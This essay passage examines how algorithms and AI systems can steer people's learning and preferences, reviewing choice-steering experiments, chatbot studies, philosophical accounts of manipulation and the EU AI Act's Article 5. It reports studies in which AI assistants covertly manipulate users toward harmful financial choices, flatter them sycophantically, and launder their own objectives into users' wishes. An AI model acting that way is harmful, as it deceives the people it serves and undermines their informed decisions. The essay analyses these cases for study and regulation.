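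CATIE stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. A simulated person in this model estimates payoffs from past experience, but also follows recent trends and sometimes repeats the last choice (inertia). If a model with inertia predicts people better than one with only reward estimates, some of the steering may have worked through repetition, and correcting people's beliefs might not undo all of it. This is an inference from which model won, however. The competition scored schedules by how often people chose the target during the 100 trials, so the score doesn't distinguish choices based on beliefs from choices based on inertia.

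### The pattern that beat the models

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the entry that steered people most, an algorithm called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). According to the blog post *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tried out the researchers' fixed schedules kept remarking that they had figured out the logic. The researchers wondered whether people would stay with an option because they could predict it, and built the algorithm around that idea.

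At first, RaCaS rewarded every second choice of the target. From the 12th trial it rewarded every third choice, then every fourth, and by the 41st trial every fifth, before shortening the gaps again toward the end. Anyone who stayed with the target could follow the pattern. If they tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only after they had committed to the target again. The algorithm still had to place 25 rewards on the other option. It put them on trials when the target was also due to give a reward, so that a person following the pattern would miss them, and left the rest for the final trials.

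The competition tested 3,521 people, 262 of whom faced RaCaS. Those 262 chose the target 69.8% of the time, an average bias of a little over one standard deviation (d = 1.16). Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of ordinary nudges at 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures. The comparison somewhat favors RaCaS, because a nudge usually has to change a single decision while people are busy with other things, whereas the algorithm could influence a person over 100 consecutive clicks.

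The results for RaCaS, which its team designed by intuition, complicate the competition's finding in favor of mathematical models. The two versions of RaCaS reached 70.4% and 69.2%, and the better one beat the best fixed schedule by somewhere between 3 and 8 percentage points. The team's best fixed schedule, also designed by intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner of the static track. The safest conclusion is that good models and good ideas about people both help.

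The people RaCaS steered earned an average of about 25 rewards, roughly what they would have got by clicking at random. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time averaged 28, while the others averaged 24.6. The more strongly a person favored either option, the less they tended to earn (a rank correlation of −0.35). This is partly because the algorithm saved many of the non-target option's rewards for the end, when only people still willing to choose that option could collect them.

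### A false estimate or a liking for patterns

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues offer two explanations of why people preferred the target. One is that people formed "a false estimate of reality established by incomplete evidence". They rarely tried the other option, and when they did, they usually found nothing because the algorithm had placed its rewards elsewhere. This gave them a reason to try it even less. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, people found about 19 rewards in 70 choices of the target (27%) and 6 or 7 in 30 choices of the other option (about 22%). That gap seems small for a preference of more than two to one, but it covers the whole session and was probably wider before the leftover rewards arrived.

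The other explanation is that people like regularity for its own sake. RaCaS had the same limit of 25 rewards a side as every other entry and still produced the largest bias. People also responded faster when they chose the target, and this difference in speed was related to how strongly they favored it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues lean toward this explanation and argue that models based only on learning from reward may be incomplete.

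The evidence doesn't show whether people's preferences changed or only their beliefs and behavior. RaCaS produced the strongest preference for the target, but it also produced the most lopsided experience of reward, so either explanation would predict that result. Quick responses could reflect a liking for the pattern or just confidence that the target yields more reward. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether predictability, a feeling of control or the reinforcing effect of correct predictions was responsible. People may also have chosen the target because they disliked uncertainty.

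The disagreement about the beginner also arises here, but in this case we know exactly what each option paid. If people misjudged what the options paid, the algorithm changed a belief, and they preferred the target because of that belief and an ordinary desire for money. If they liked the regularity, they wanted something besides money. The strongly biased people earned an average of 3.4 fewer rewards than the evenly split ones, a difference of 3.4 cents. A person who enjoyed following the pattern might reasonably accept that loss for a less tedious task, in which case their lower earnings don't show that the algorithm made them worse off.

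People's liking for regularity does not show that learning changes fundamental preferences, because they could have liked patterns long before they encountered RaCaS. The algorithm would then have given the target a feature they already valued, just as a better route gave the beginner more of what they already enjoyed. Stigler and Becker could easily accept this by adding predictability to the list of things people want. The algorithm would have changed a fundamental preference only if people came away liking patterns more than before, or liking the target square itself, perhaps because it had so often appeared with a smiling face.

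A modified task could distinguish these possibilities. Dan and Loewenstein suggest extending their competition by showing people what the option they didn't choose would have paid. Incomplete sampling could then no longer give anyone a false estimate, so if people still favored the target under RaCaS, the pattern itself would be the more likely reason. A researcher could then add a round in which each square pays at random a quarter of the time, and people know this. Anyone who had favored the target only because of a false estimate or a liking for the pattern should now be indifferent. Anyone who still favored it might have come to like the target itself, although habit could also explain the choice.

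Shani-Narkiss and colleagues analyzed only the choices from the competition, so we don't know what the 262 people would have chosen after learning that the two sides had carried equal rewards, or whether their preference lasted beyond the hundredth click. They call for later studies to ask people how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

### Steering a partner in a shared kitchen

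People can also learn from the actions of a program they share a task with, without any schedule of rewards. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. "Offline" means the program learned from recordings of people playing with each other and never experimented on anyone during training.

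None of the recordings showed one player successfully influencing another on the new tasks, so the agent had to combine pieces of different recordings. In one recording, a player might put a plate down by mistake, and in another, a player might pick up a plate because it was nearby. From such pieces, the agent learned to leave a plate next to its human partner when the partner was better placed to serve the soup. In the example the researchers describe, the partner drops an onion and picks up the plate.

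A second experiment targeted the partner's strategy as well as their next move. In this version, soups made only of tomatoes scored double. In the recordings for it, one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The agent compressed the most recent stretch of play into a few numbers that predicted what would happen next. Hong and colleagues call these numbers the partner's latent strategy. The agent then blocked the way to the onions until the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes, and went back to its own work.

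Ten people played with the agents, for 30 games of 400 time steps with each method and kitchen layout. The teams scored much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. To check that the agent wasn't simply better at the game, the researchers also paired it with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. With that partner, all the methods did about equally well, so the advantage with human partners must have come largely from the humans changing what they did.

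In opponent-shaping terms, the agent changed the partner's policy. The latent strategy can't show whether anything else changed, because the agent learned it to predict play, and anything that sends a person toward the tomatoes will produce much the same numbers. The partner might have concluded that the onions were hard to reach, worked out that tomatoes scored more, or settled into a routine. Hong and colleagues report scores within games, but not whether people kept fetching tomatoes with a different teammate or what they did once someone had explained the blocking.

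The case shows that steering a learner can serve the learner's own goals, since the partner wanted a high score and the agent helped them get one. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability would do harm if the agent had the wrong objective, and give recommender systems as an example.

### Weeks of conversation with an AI

People have little opportunity to acquire a new taste in a few minutes of clicking for small payments. Some recent chatbot studies lasted weeks and dealt with things people care about more, such as whom to confide in. The researchers had much less control over what each person learned from moment to moment, but they measured preferences directly and repeatedly.

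Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to talk about it with a human or an AI. In two of their experiments, they then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other, and the final analysis covered 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human.

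People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, even if they had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues then ran a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

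These results go beyond the squares task in two ways. First, participants were asked whom they would want to talk to in the future, which extends beyond the conversation itself. Second, participants in the five-minute experiments knew beforehand whether their partner was an AI, so the new preference didn't depend on mistaking a machine for a person. But knowing that a partner is an AI is different from knowing that the conversation may change what one wants, and only knowing about that possible change would be comparable to telling the beginner how the assistant had planned their month.

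The shift could still come from a change in beliefs. Before the conversation, people expected humans to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental, and these expectations best predicted which they chose. Someone who expected an AI to be cold and found it kind would have a good reason to choose it next time, even if what they wanted from a listener hadn't changed. This would also explain why only personal conversations mattered over the 28 days, since people learn little about how an AI responds to grief from an hour spent discussing recipes. But people who confide in an AI every day might grow attached to it, which would produce the same shift.

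Shi and colleagues asked about beliefs before and after the five-minute conversation. Researchers could use such ratings to look for people who became more willing to choose the AI while their opinion of its qualities stayed the same. A changed belief would poorly explain their greater willingness, unless it concerned a quality the questions left out.

In other studies, researchers varied how the AI behaved. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment with 20 daily sessions in which researchers used a steering vector to control how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the person. A steering vector is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a tendency. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were emotional or political and whether the AI personalized its replies.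 The effects depended on both how strongly the AI sought a relationship and how much exposure people had to it. A graded effect in a randomized experiment is good evidence that the AI's behavior influenced people's preferences, but it doesn't show whether people learned what such an AI was like or came to want something new from one.

Steering may also affect how people respond to things the AI isn't involved in. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks without telling them which style of AI they had. Its title describes the effect of sycophantic AI, which tends to flatter and agree. Of these results, this is perhaps the closest to a change in the reward r, because an evening with the same friends became less satisfying. But people can find something less satisfying by comparison without wanting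 anything different. For example, a swimmer who has spent a month in the tropics may find her usual pool cold, even though she liked warm water just as much before the trip.

Conversation can also change choices much faster. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared people's choices before and after they talked to an AI assistant. In financial decisions, 61.4% of cases shifted toward a harmful option when the assistant was covertly manipulative, compared with 28.3% when it was neutral. In emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the assistant more elaborate manipulation strategies made almost no difference. However, a shift immediately after a conversation could come from believing a false claim, in which case a later fact-check would reverse it.

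Studies that ask people what they prefer have a further difficulty, because people can also learn how to answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deliberately taught people rules for answering. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgments of which of two pieces of behavior is better. Some participants learned to favor whichever piece collected more reward, and others learned to favor whichever was closer to the best possible behavior. Each group's answers fitted its rule better than those of a control group whose training included neither rule. A person who had learned to count rewards might prefer a lucky blunder to a sensible move that hadn't earned a reward yet. After learning to look for mistakes, the same person might choose the sensible move, while still wanting the same result from the game.

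## When steering someone's learning is preference manipulation

Accusing an assistant of preference manipulation means claiming both that a preference changed and that the assistant changed it by illegitimate means. In the investment task, the greedy adversary won people's trust and then kept their money. Most people would call that manipulation, but the investors' preferences presumably didn't change, since they wanted money throughout. A friend who openly coaxes someone into a year of dance classes may change what they enjoy for the rest of their life, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

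Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe a case of manipulation that involves no new goal or false belief. Someone loves martinis but worries about gaining weight, and agrees that they shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Their friends secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. The decision is better by the person's own standards, but Susser and colleagues still count the friends' posting as manipulation because the friends covertly inserted themselves into the decision.

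### Changes a person would permit

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright preference manipulation based on what people want for their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wanting to lose one's sexist instincts. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, someone might be happy to come to love running, but not through subliminal messages.

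On this account, the same month's schedule can be permissible for a beginner who asked the assistant to turn them into a runner, but not for one who asked for a fair trial of both activities, because only the first got what they wanted. Franklin and colleagues also cite Colburn's argument that hidden methods are wrong because they keep people from correctly understanding why they have a preference. A beginner who says "I run because I never enjoyed the pool" is in this position if the assistant scheduled their swims for the pool's worst hours.

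The account is less helpful for deciding whether a preference changed at all, because Franklin and colleagues define preference so broadly. Their definition covers any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, including emotional reactions, habits and even some beliefs. If two bad swims make the beginner dislike the pool, their preference has already changed under this definition. Nearly all successful steering would then change a preference, and whether it was manipulation would depend almost entirely on the means.

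### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Philosophers disagree about which forms of influence are manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason can make the category too narrow or too broad. If bypassing reason means leaving out a person's deliberation entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, guilt trips and flattery aren't manipulation, because their targets do deliberate. If it means any influence that isn't a rational argument, dressing well for a job interview is manipulation. This broad reading would also cover evaluative conditioning. Pleasant weather can make a beginner fonder of running without giving them a reason to run, but it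 would be odd to say that anyone who suggests a run on a sunny day is manipulating them.

Susser and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the person is aware of the influence, not whether it is rational. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgment. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim understands this and chooses accordingly. Manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. People who know that someone is trying to steer them can weigh that like any other fact. Susser and colleagues add in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. An assistant that relied on a beginner's tendency to give up after two bad sessions would meet that condition too.

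This definition fits opponent shaping closely, because a naive learner doesn't take into account that anyone is steering it.

The main objection is that much of what people call manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or the aim. Accounts based on pressure handle such cases better, because nagging and sulking make refusal unpleasant without making it impossible. But these accounts don't cover the friends with the articles, who put no pressure on anyone.

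The philosopher Robert Noggle's trickery account, proposed in 1996, holds that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice. Susser and colleagues object with a second martini case. This time the friends don't want to drink alone, so they openly parade the finest martinis in front of someone who shouldn't have one. The person wants what they ought not to want, but knows exactly what the friends are doing and makes their own decision. Susser and colleagues conclude that the friends did not manipulate this person. That conclusion is debatable, since plenty of people in that position would say their friends had manipulated them.

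Work from 2025 tries to cover trickery and pressure together. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgment, as when a tired parent gives in to nagging. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine it, which can include getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, because cases are only more or less like the clearest examples. Manipulation may be hidden, exploit a vulnerability or have effects the person doesn't want, but it doesn't require any particular set of these features. Cohen also denies that manipulation is even typically bad, so on this view showing that an assistant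 manipulated someone wouldn't show that it did anything wrong.

Accounts of manipulation based on mistakes apply easily to false beliefs but less easily to new likings. Suppose an assistant secretly scheduled a beginner's runs for fine mornings until the beginner loved running for its own sake. The beginner may know all the facts and act on their best judgment. Noggle's 1996 account allows for faulty desires, but Susser and colleagues explain these as desires for things a person has no reason to want. There are good reasons to want to run, so it is hard to say what mistake the beginner has made. The hidden-influence account avoids this difficulty because it depends on how the liking came about, not on whether it is a good one to have.

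### Applying the idea to machines

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose four criteria for manipulation by AI: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Carroll was also the lead author of the paper that modeled Bob and the conspiracy theories, published a year later.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. In Carroll and colleagues' causal diagram, this incentive exists if a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person. The system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects its objective. They stress that this doesn't imply anything like a human mind. The intent criterion is meant to exclude flukes, such as a system that manipulates someone once while trying actions at random.

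LOLA meets both criteria by design. Its objective accounts for how the shaper's policy changes the learner's next update and how that update changes the shaper's reward, and the algorithm calculates this effect before acting. Intent is harder to establish for a method like M-FOS, which has no explicit model of the learner to inspect. Carroll and colleagues note this problem for model-free systems in general and suggest that tools for examining a network's internals might help.

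Covertness and harm depend on the situation. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. An influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. But the researchers find it difficult to say what people have to know. The beginner knows that an assistant sets the schedule but may not know how it picks the hours, what its training rewarded, or who profits from their running.

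Carroll and colleagues discuss a counterfactual definition of harm, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Suppose the assistant books every swim at the most crowded hours, when 80% of swims are bad, and the beginner quits once bad swims outnumber good ones. The beginner is then certain to quit eventually. At ordinary hours, about 31% of such beginners would have quit anyway, so the crowded schedule makes the difference for the other 69%. But if the comparison is with an assistant that keeps scheduling trial swims forever, almost nobody would have given up swimming for good, so the crowded schedule makes the difference in nearly every case. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty in choosing a comparison for recommender systems, where "no recommender" could mean random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's product.

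They also reject a much simpler test that counts any significant change in preference as manipulation. People change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better. Even a rule against all intentional influence would go too far. A program that orders math exercises to help students learn is useless unless it changes what they believe, and students can ask for that kind of influence.

### Four ways to steer a learner

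Suppose an adult signs up for swimming lessons to get comfortable in the water. The teacher starts with games in the warm shallow pool and leaves swimming lengths in cold water until the pupil has grown fond of the place. Pupils who enjoy themselves book more lessons, so the teacher has an incentive to teach this way. But the teacher would happily explain the plan, and it would work about as well if the pupil knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Alan Strudler's idea that manipulation has its effect only because the person is unaware of how it works. By that test the teacher isn't manipulating anyone, even if the warm water works partly by conditioning. The pupil could still draw a wrong conclusion, such as that the sea will be just as gentle.

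An exercise app with a covert reward schedule is quite different. Suppose it pays small cash bonuses, the same number for runs as for swims, and times them as the adversary did with the two squares, so that the beginner comes to think running pays better. The influence is hidden and induces a false belief, so it would count as manipulation on most accounts. It's less clear that the app harms the beginner, who may lose only a little money and gain a healthy habit. But harm can't be essential to manipulation if secretly helping a dieting friend is manipulation.

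By the same accounts, booking only crowded hours is manipulation if the assistant does it to discourage swimming. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine can exert something like coercive power over people who rely on it by hiding some results. An assistant that never offers a quiet hour also restricts a person's options. But unlike a coerced person, this beginner doesn't know what is going on, because they don't know that the quiet hours exist.

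The assistant might also book crowded hours with no such plan, because its training rewarded completed runs and it doesn't track whether the swims are a fair sample. This might not count as manipulation under an account that requires intent. It more likely would under Michael Klenk's account, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which holds that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. That may describe many AI systems better than a deliberate plot does.

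The hardest case is an assistant that keeps drawing attention to a single feature. After every session it sends the beginner a true and friendly message about the company at the running club, and it never mentions that swimming is slightly better for their health. The beginner can see the messages, but they could also see the articles about calories. If they don't know that the messages are meant to get them running, Susser and colleagues should count this as manipulation too. If they do know, twenty messages a day could still become nagging.

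On Noggle's 1996 account, whether the messages are manipulative depends on how relevant company is to the choice. They corrected a mistake if company matters to the beginner and they had overlooked it, but caused one if it matters little. Dietrich and List's model describes this kind of steering best, but it doesn't specify which features ought to motivate someone, so calling the beginner's new attention to company excessive requires a standard from outside the model.

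The table combines these judgments with the views of what learning changes, on the assumption that the beginner doesn't know what the messages are for. "Preference manipulation" here means only changing a fundamental preference by hidden influence.

| View of what changed | Swimming teacher | Covert rewards | Crowded hours | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only behavior | No: a new routine | No: exploitation | No: exploitation | No: a new routine |
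| Beliefs and skills | No: skill and better information | No: a false belief about running | No: a false belief about swimming | No: a reminder |
| Fundamental preferences, in some cases | No: a new liking, openly encouraged | Yes, if they now like running itself | Yes, if they now dislike swimming itself | Yes, if company newly matters to them |
| Discovery of existing likings | No: they find a liking | No: they misjudge what they like | No: a liking stays undiscovered | No: they notice a liking |
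| Construction of preferences | No: they build a liking with open help | Yes, if the new preference lasts | Yes, if the new preference lasts | Yes, if the new preference lasts |

On every view, the teacher is not manipulating preferences, but the reasons differ. If lessons only improve skill and information, the reason is that no preference has changed, whereas if lessons can create a liking, the reason is the teacher's openness. If the teacher had a secret arrangement with the pool's owner and hid the whole plan, the answer would change to "yes" in the third and fifth rows and stay the same in the others.

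The views differ most clearly in the case of the crowded hours. On the discovery view, the beginner can complain that the assistant cheated them out of something they would have enjoyed, while on the construction view they can complain only that it made a decision about who they would become without asking them.

The conditions in the table mark where evidence is missing. For example, nobody knows whether the people steered between the two squares came to like the target itself. If they didn't, the covert schedule was still manipulative, but it changed a belief or a habit rather than a preference.

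### What the EU prohibits

A law against manipulation can avoid the dispute about preferences by regulating behavior. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does this. In the Official Journal version that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system if all of the following hold:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
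- the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- this causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

None of these conditions is about preferences. A system could break the law without changing what its users fundamentally want, if it misled them into a seriously harmful decision. It could also give people entirely new desires and not break this rule, provided they stayed well informed or came to no significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) separately covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

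The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, includes techniques that people aren't conscious of and ones they know about but can't control or resist. The Act therefore doesn't require manipulation to be covert, unlike Susser and colleagues. The harm can be unintended, and it can build up over time, which matters for steering that works a little each morning. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applied three of Carroll and colleagues' criteria to the Act before its text was final, likewise treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

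The swimming teacher is clearly safe, since people teach swimming without AI and an equally open AI teacher would impair nobody's decision. The crowded schedule probably meets the condition on informed decisions if the assistant chose the hours to mislead. If an unexpected event crowded the pool, the recital suggests that one may not be able to presume an intention to distort behavior. The law also requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the 31% of beginners who would have quit regardless do not meet that condition.

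The requirement of significant harm is the biggest obstacle. By the earlier figures, the beginner who went on thirty runs instead of thirty swims had six fewer enjoyable sessions on average. The recital refers to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or finances. A patient with bad knees who gave up the only exercise they could keep doing would have a much stronger case. The recital exempts lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, when it follows medical standards such as explicit consent. A well-run trial of an exercise assistant for cardiac patients should therefore be allowed, but the exemption would hardly protect a clinic whose assistant secretly steered patients toward running to sell shoes.

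*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that the draft Act focused on subliminal techniques. The final text covers others too. The commentary also asked lawmakers to recognize harm to people's time and autonomy, and argued that companies should have to distinguish between giving someone information, briefly changing their mood and "hacking" their preferences. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't name time or autonomy as harms or require anyone to draw those distinctions.

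It is still unclear how strictly authorities will apply the rule. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that authorities had announced no enforcement by about February 2026. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding. The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, added prohibitions on certain AI-generated sexual material but didn't change the rules on manipulation.

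### Whether to use the term widely or narrowly

If "preference manipulation" also covered steering what people learn about their own likings, the table would count the covert rewards, the crowded hours and perhaps the messages as manipulation on the discovery view too. The argument for this wider use starts with the beginner, who now sincerely wants to run, whatever the crowded hours changed. They will defend that choice to friends and turn down a free pass to the pool. Because they have never had a quiet swim, they have no reason to suspect a mistake and so can't complain.

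The assistant can also defend itself by pointing out that it only scheduled what the beginner asked for. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this pattern "preference laundering". Through prolonged interaction, a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, and the system then seems to serve their wishes. A narrow definition could let a company keep this defense merely because the steering worked through beliefs.

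A practical argument supports the same conclusion. If nobody can reliably tell a changed preference from a changed belief, a rule that requires proof of a changed preference will rarely catch anyone. Current measures don't solve this problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective, and measures it by how far people's beliefs shift during a conversation. That is a sensible way to study advice without doing lasting damage, but it would miss a change in someone's preferences if their beliefs stayed the same.

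Kanwal and Tran propose directly limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them, at each step and over the whole period. If nobody can observe the preferences, they suggest comparing how people choose in a fixed situation. Under the exponential choice rule, the beginner who expected 70% of swims to be good would swim about 55% of the time. After the month, the beginner swims 44% of the time, whether they have come to expect fewer good swims or to value a good swim less. The measure therefore gives the same gap of 11 percentage points in both cases.

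However, the distinction matters when someone tries to undo the effects. Correcting a beginner's false belief with accurate information is plainly an improvement by the beginner's own standards. But information won't restore the preference of a beginner who has come to care less about a good swim. That might take more conditioning, which would also steer their preferences and would need their consent. They might reasonably refuse, since they now like the life they have.

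The wider use also suggests that changing a belief and changing a fundamental preference raise the same problem, which obscures who is entitled to judge the result. If only a belief changed, the beginner before the month and the beginner after it would agree on what counts as a good outcome once both had the facts, but if a fundamental preference changed, they might disagree even then, as the artist and the banker did.

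The narrow use of "preference manipulation" is better, mainly because using the term narrowly doesn't have to mean excusing anyone. An assistant that books crowded hours to put someone off swimming has manipulated them, whether it changed a belief or a liking. Article 5 shows that a prohibition can also apply without that distinction. The argument about laundering is a good reason not to accept people's requests as proof that a system served them well, but one can reject that defense without claiming that the system changed what they fundamentally want.

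However, information can undo a false belief only if someone has it and the person trusts it, and a beginner may be especially unlikely to believe an assistant that has steered them for a month. If the beginner had no settled liking to begin with, learning the truth about the pool's timetable would help them understand how they came to prefer running. They still wouldn't know what they would have preferred otherwise, and there may be no answer to that.
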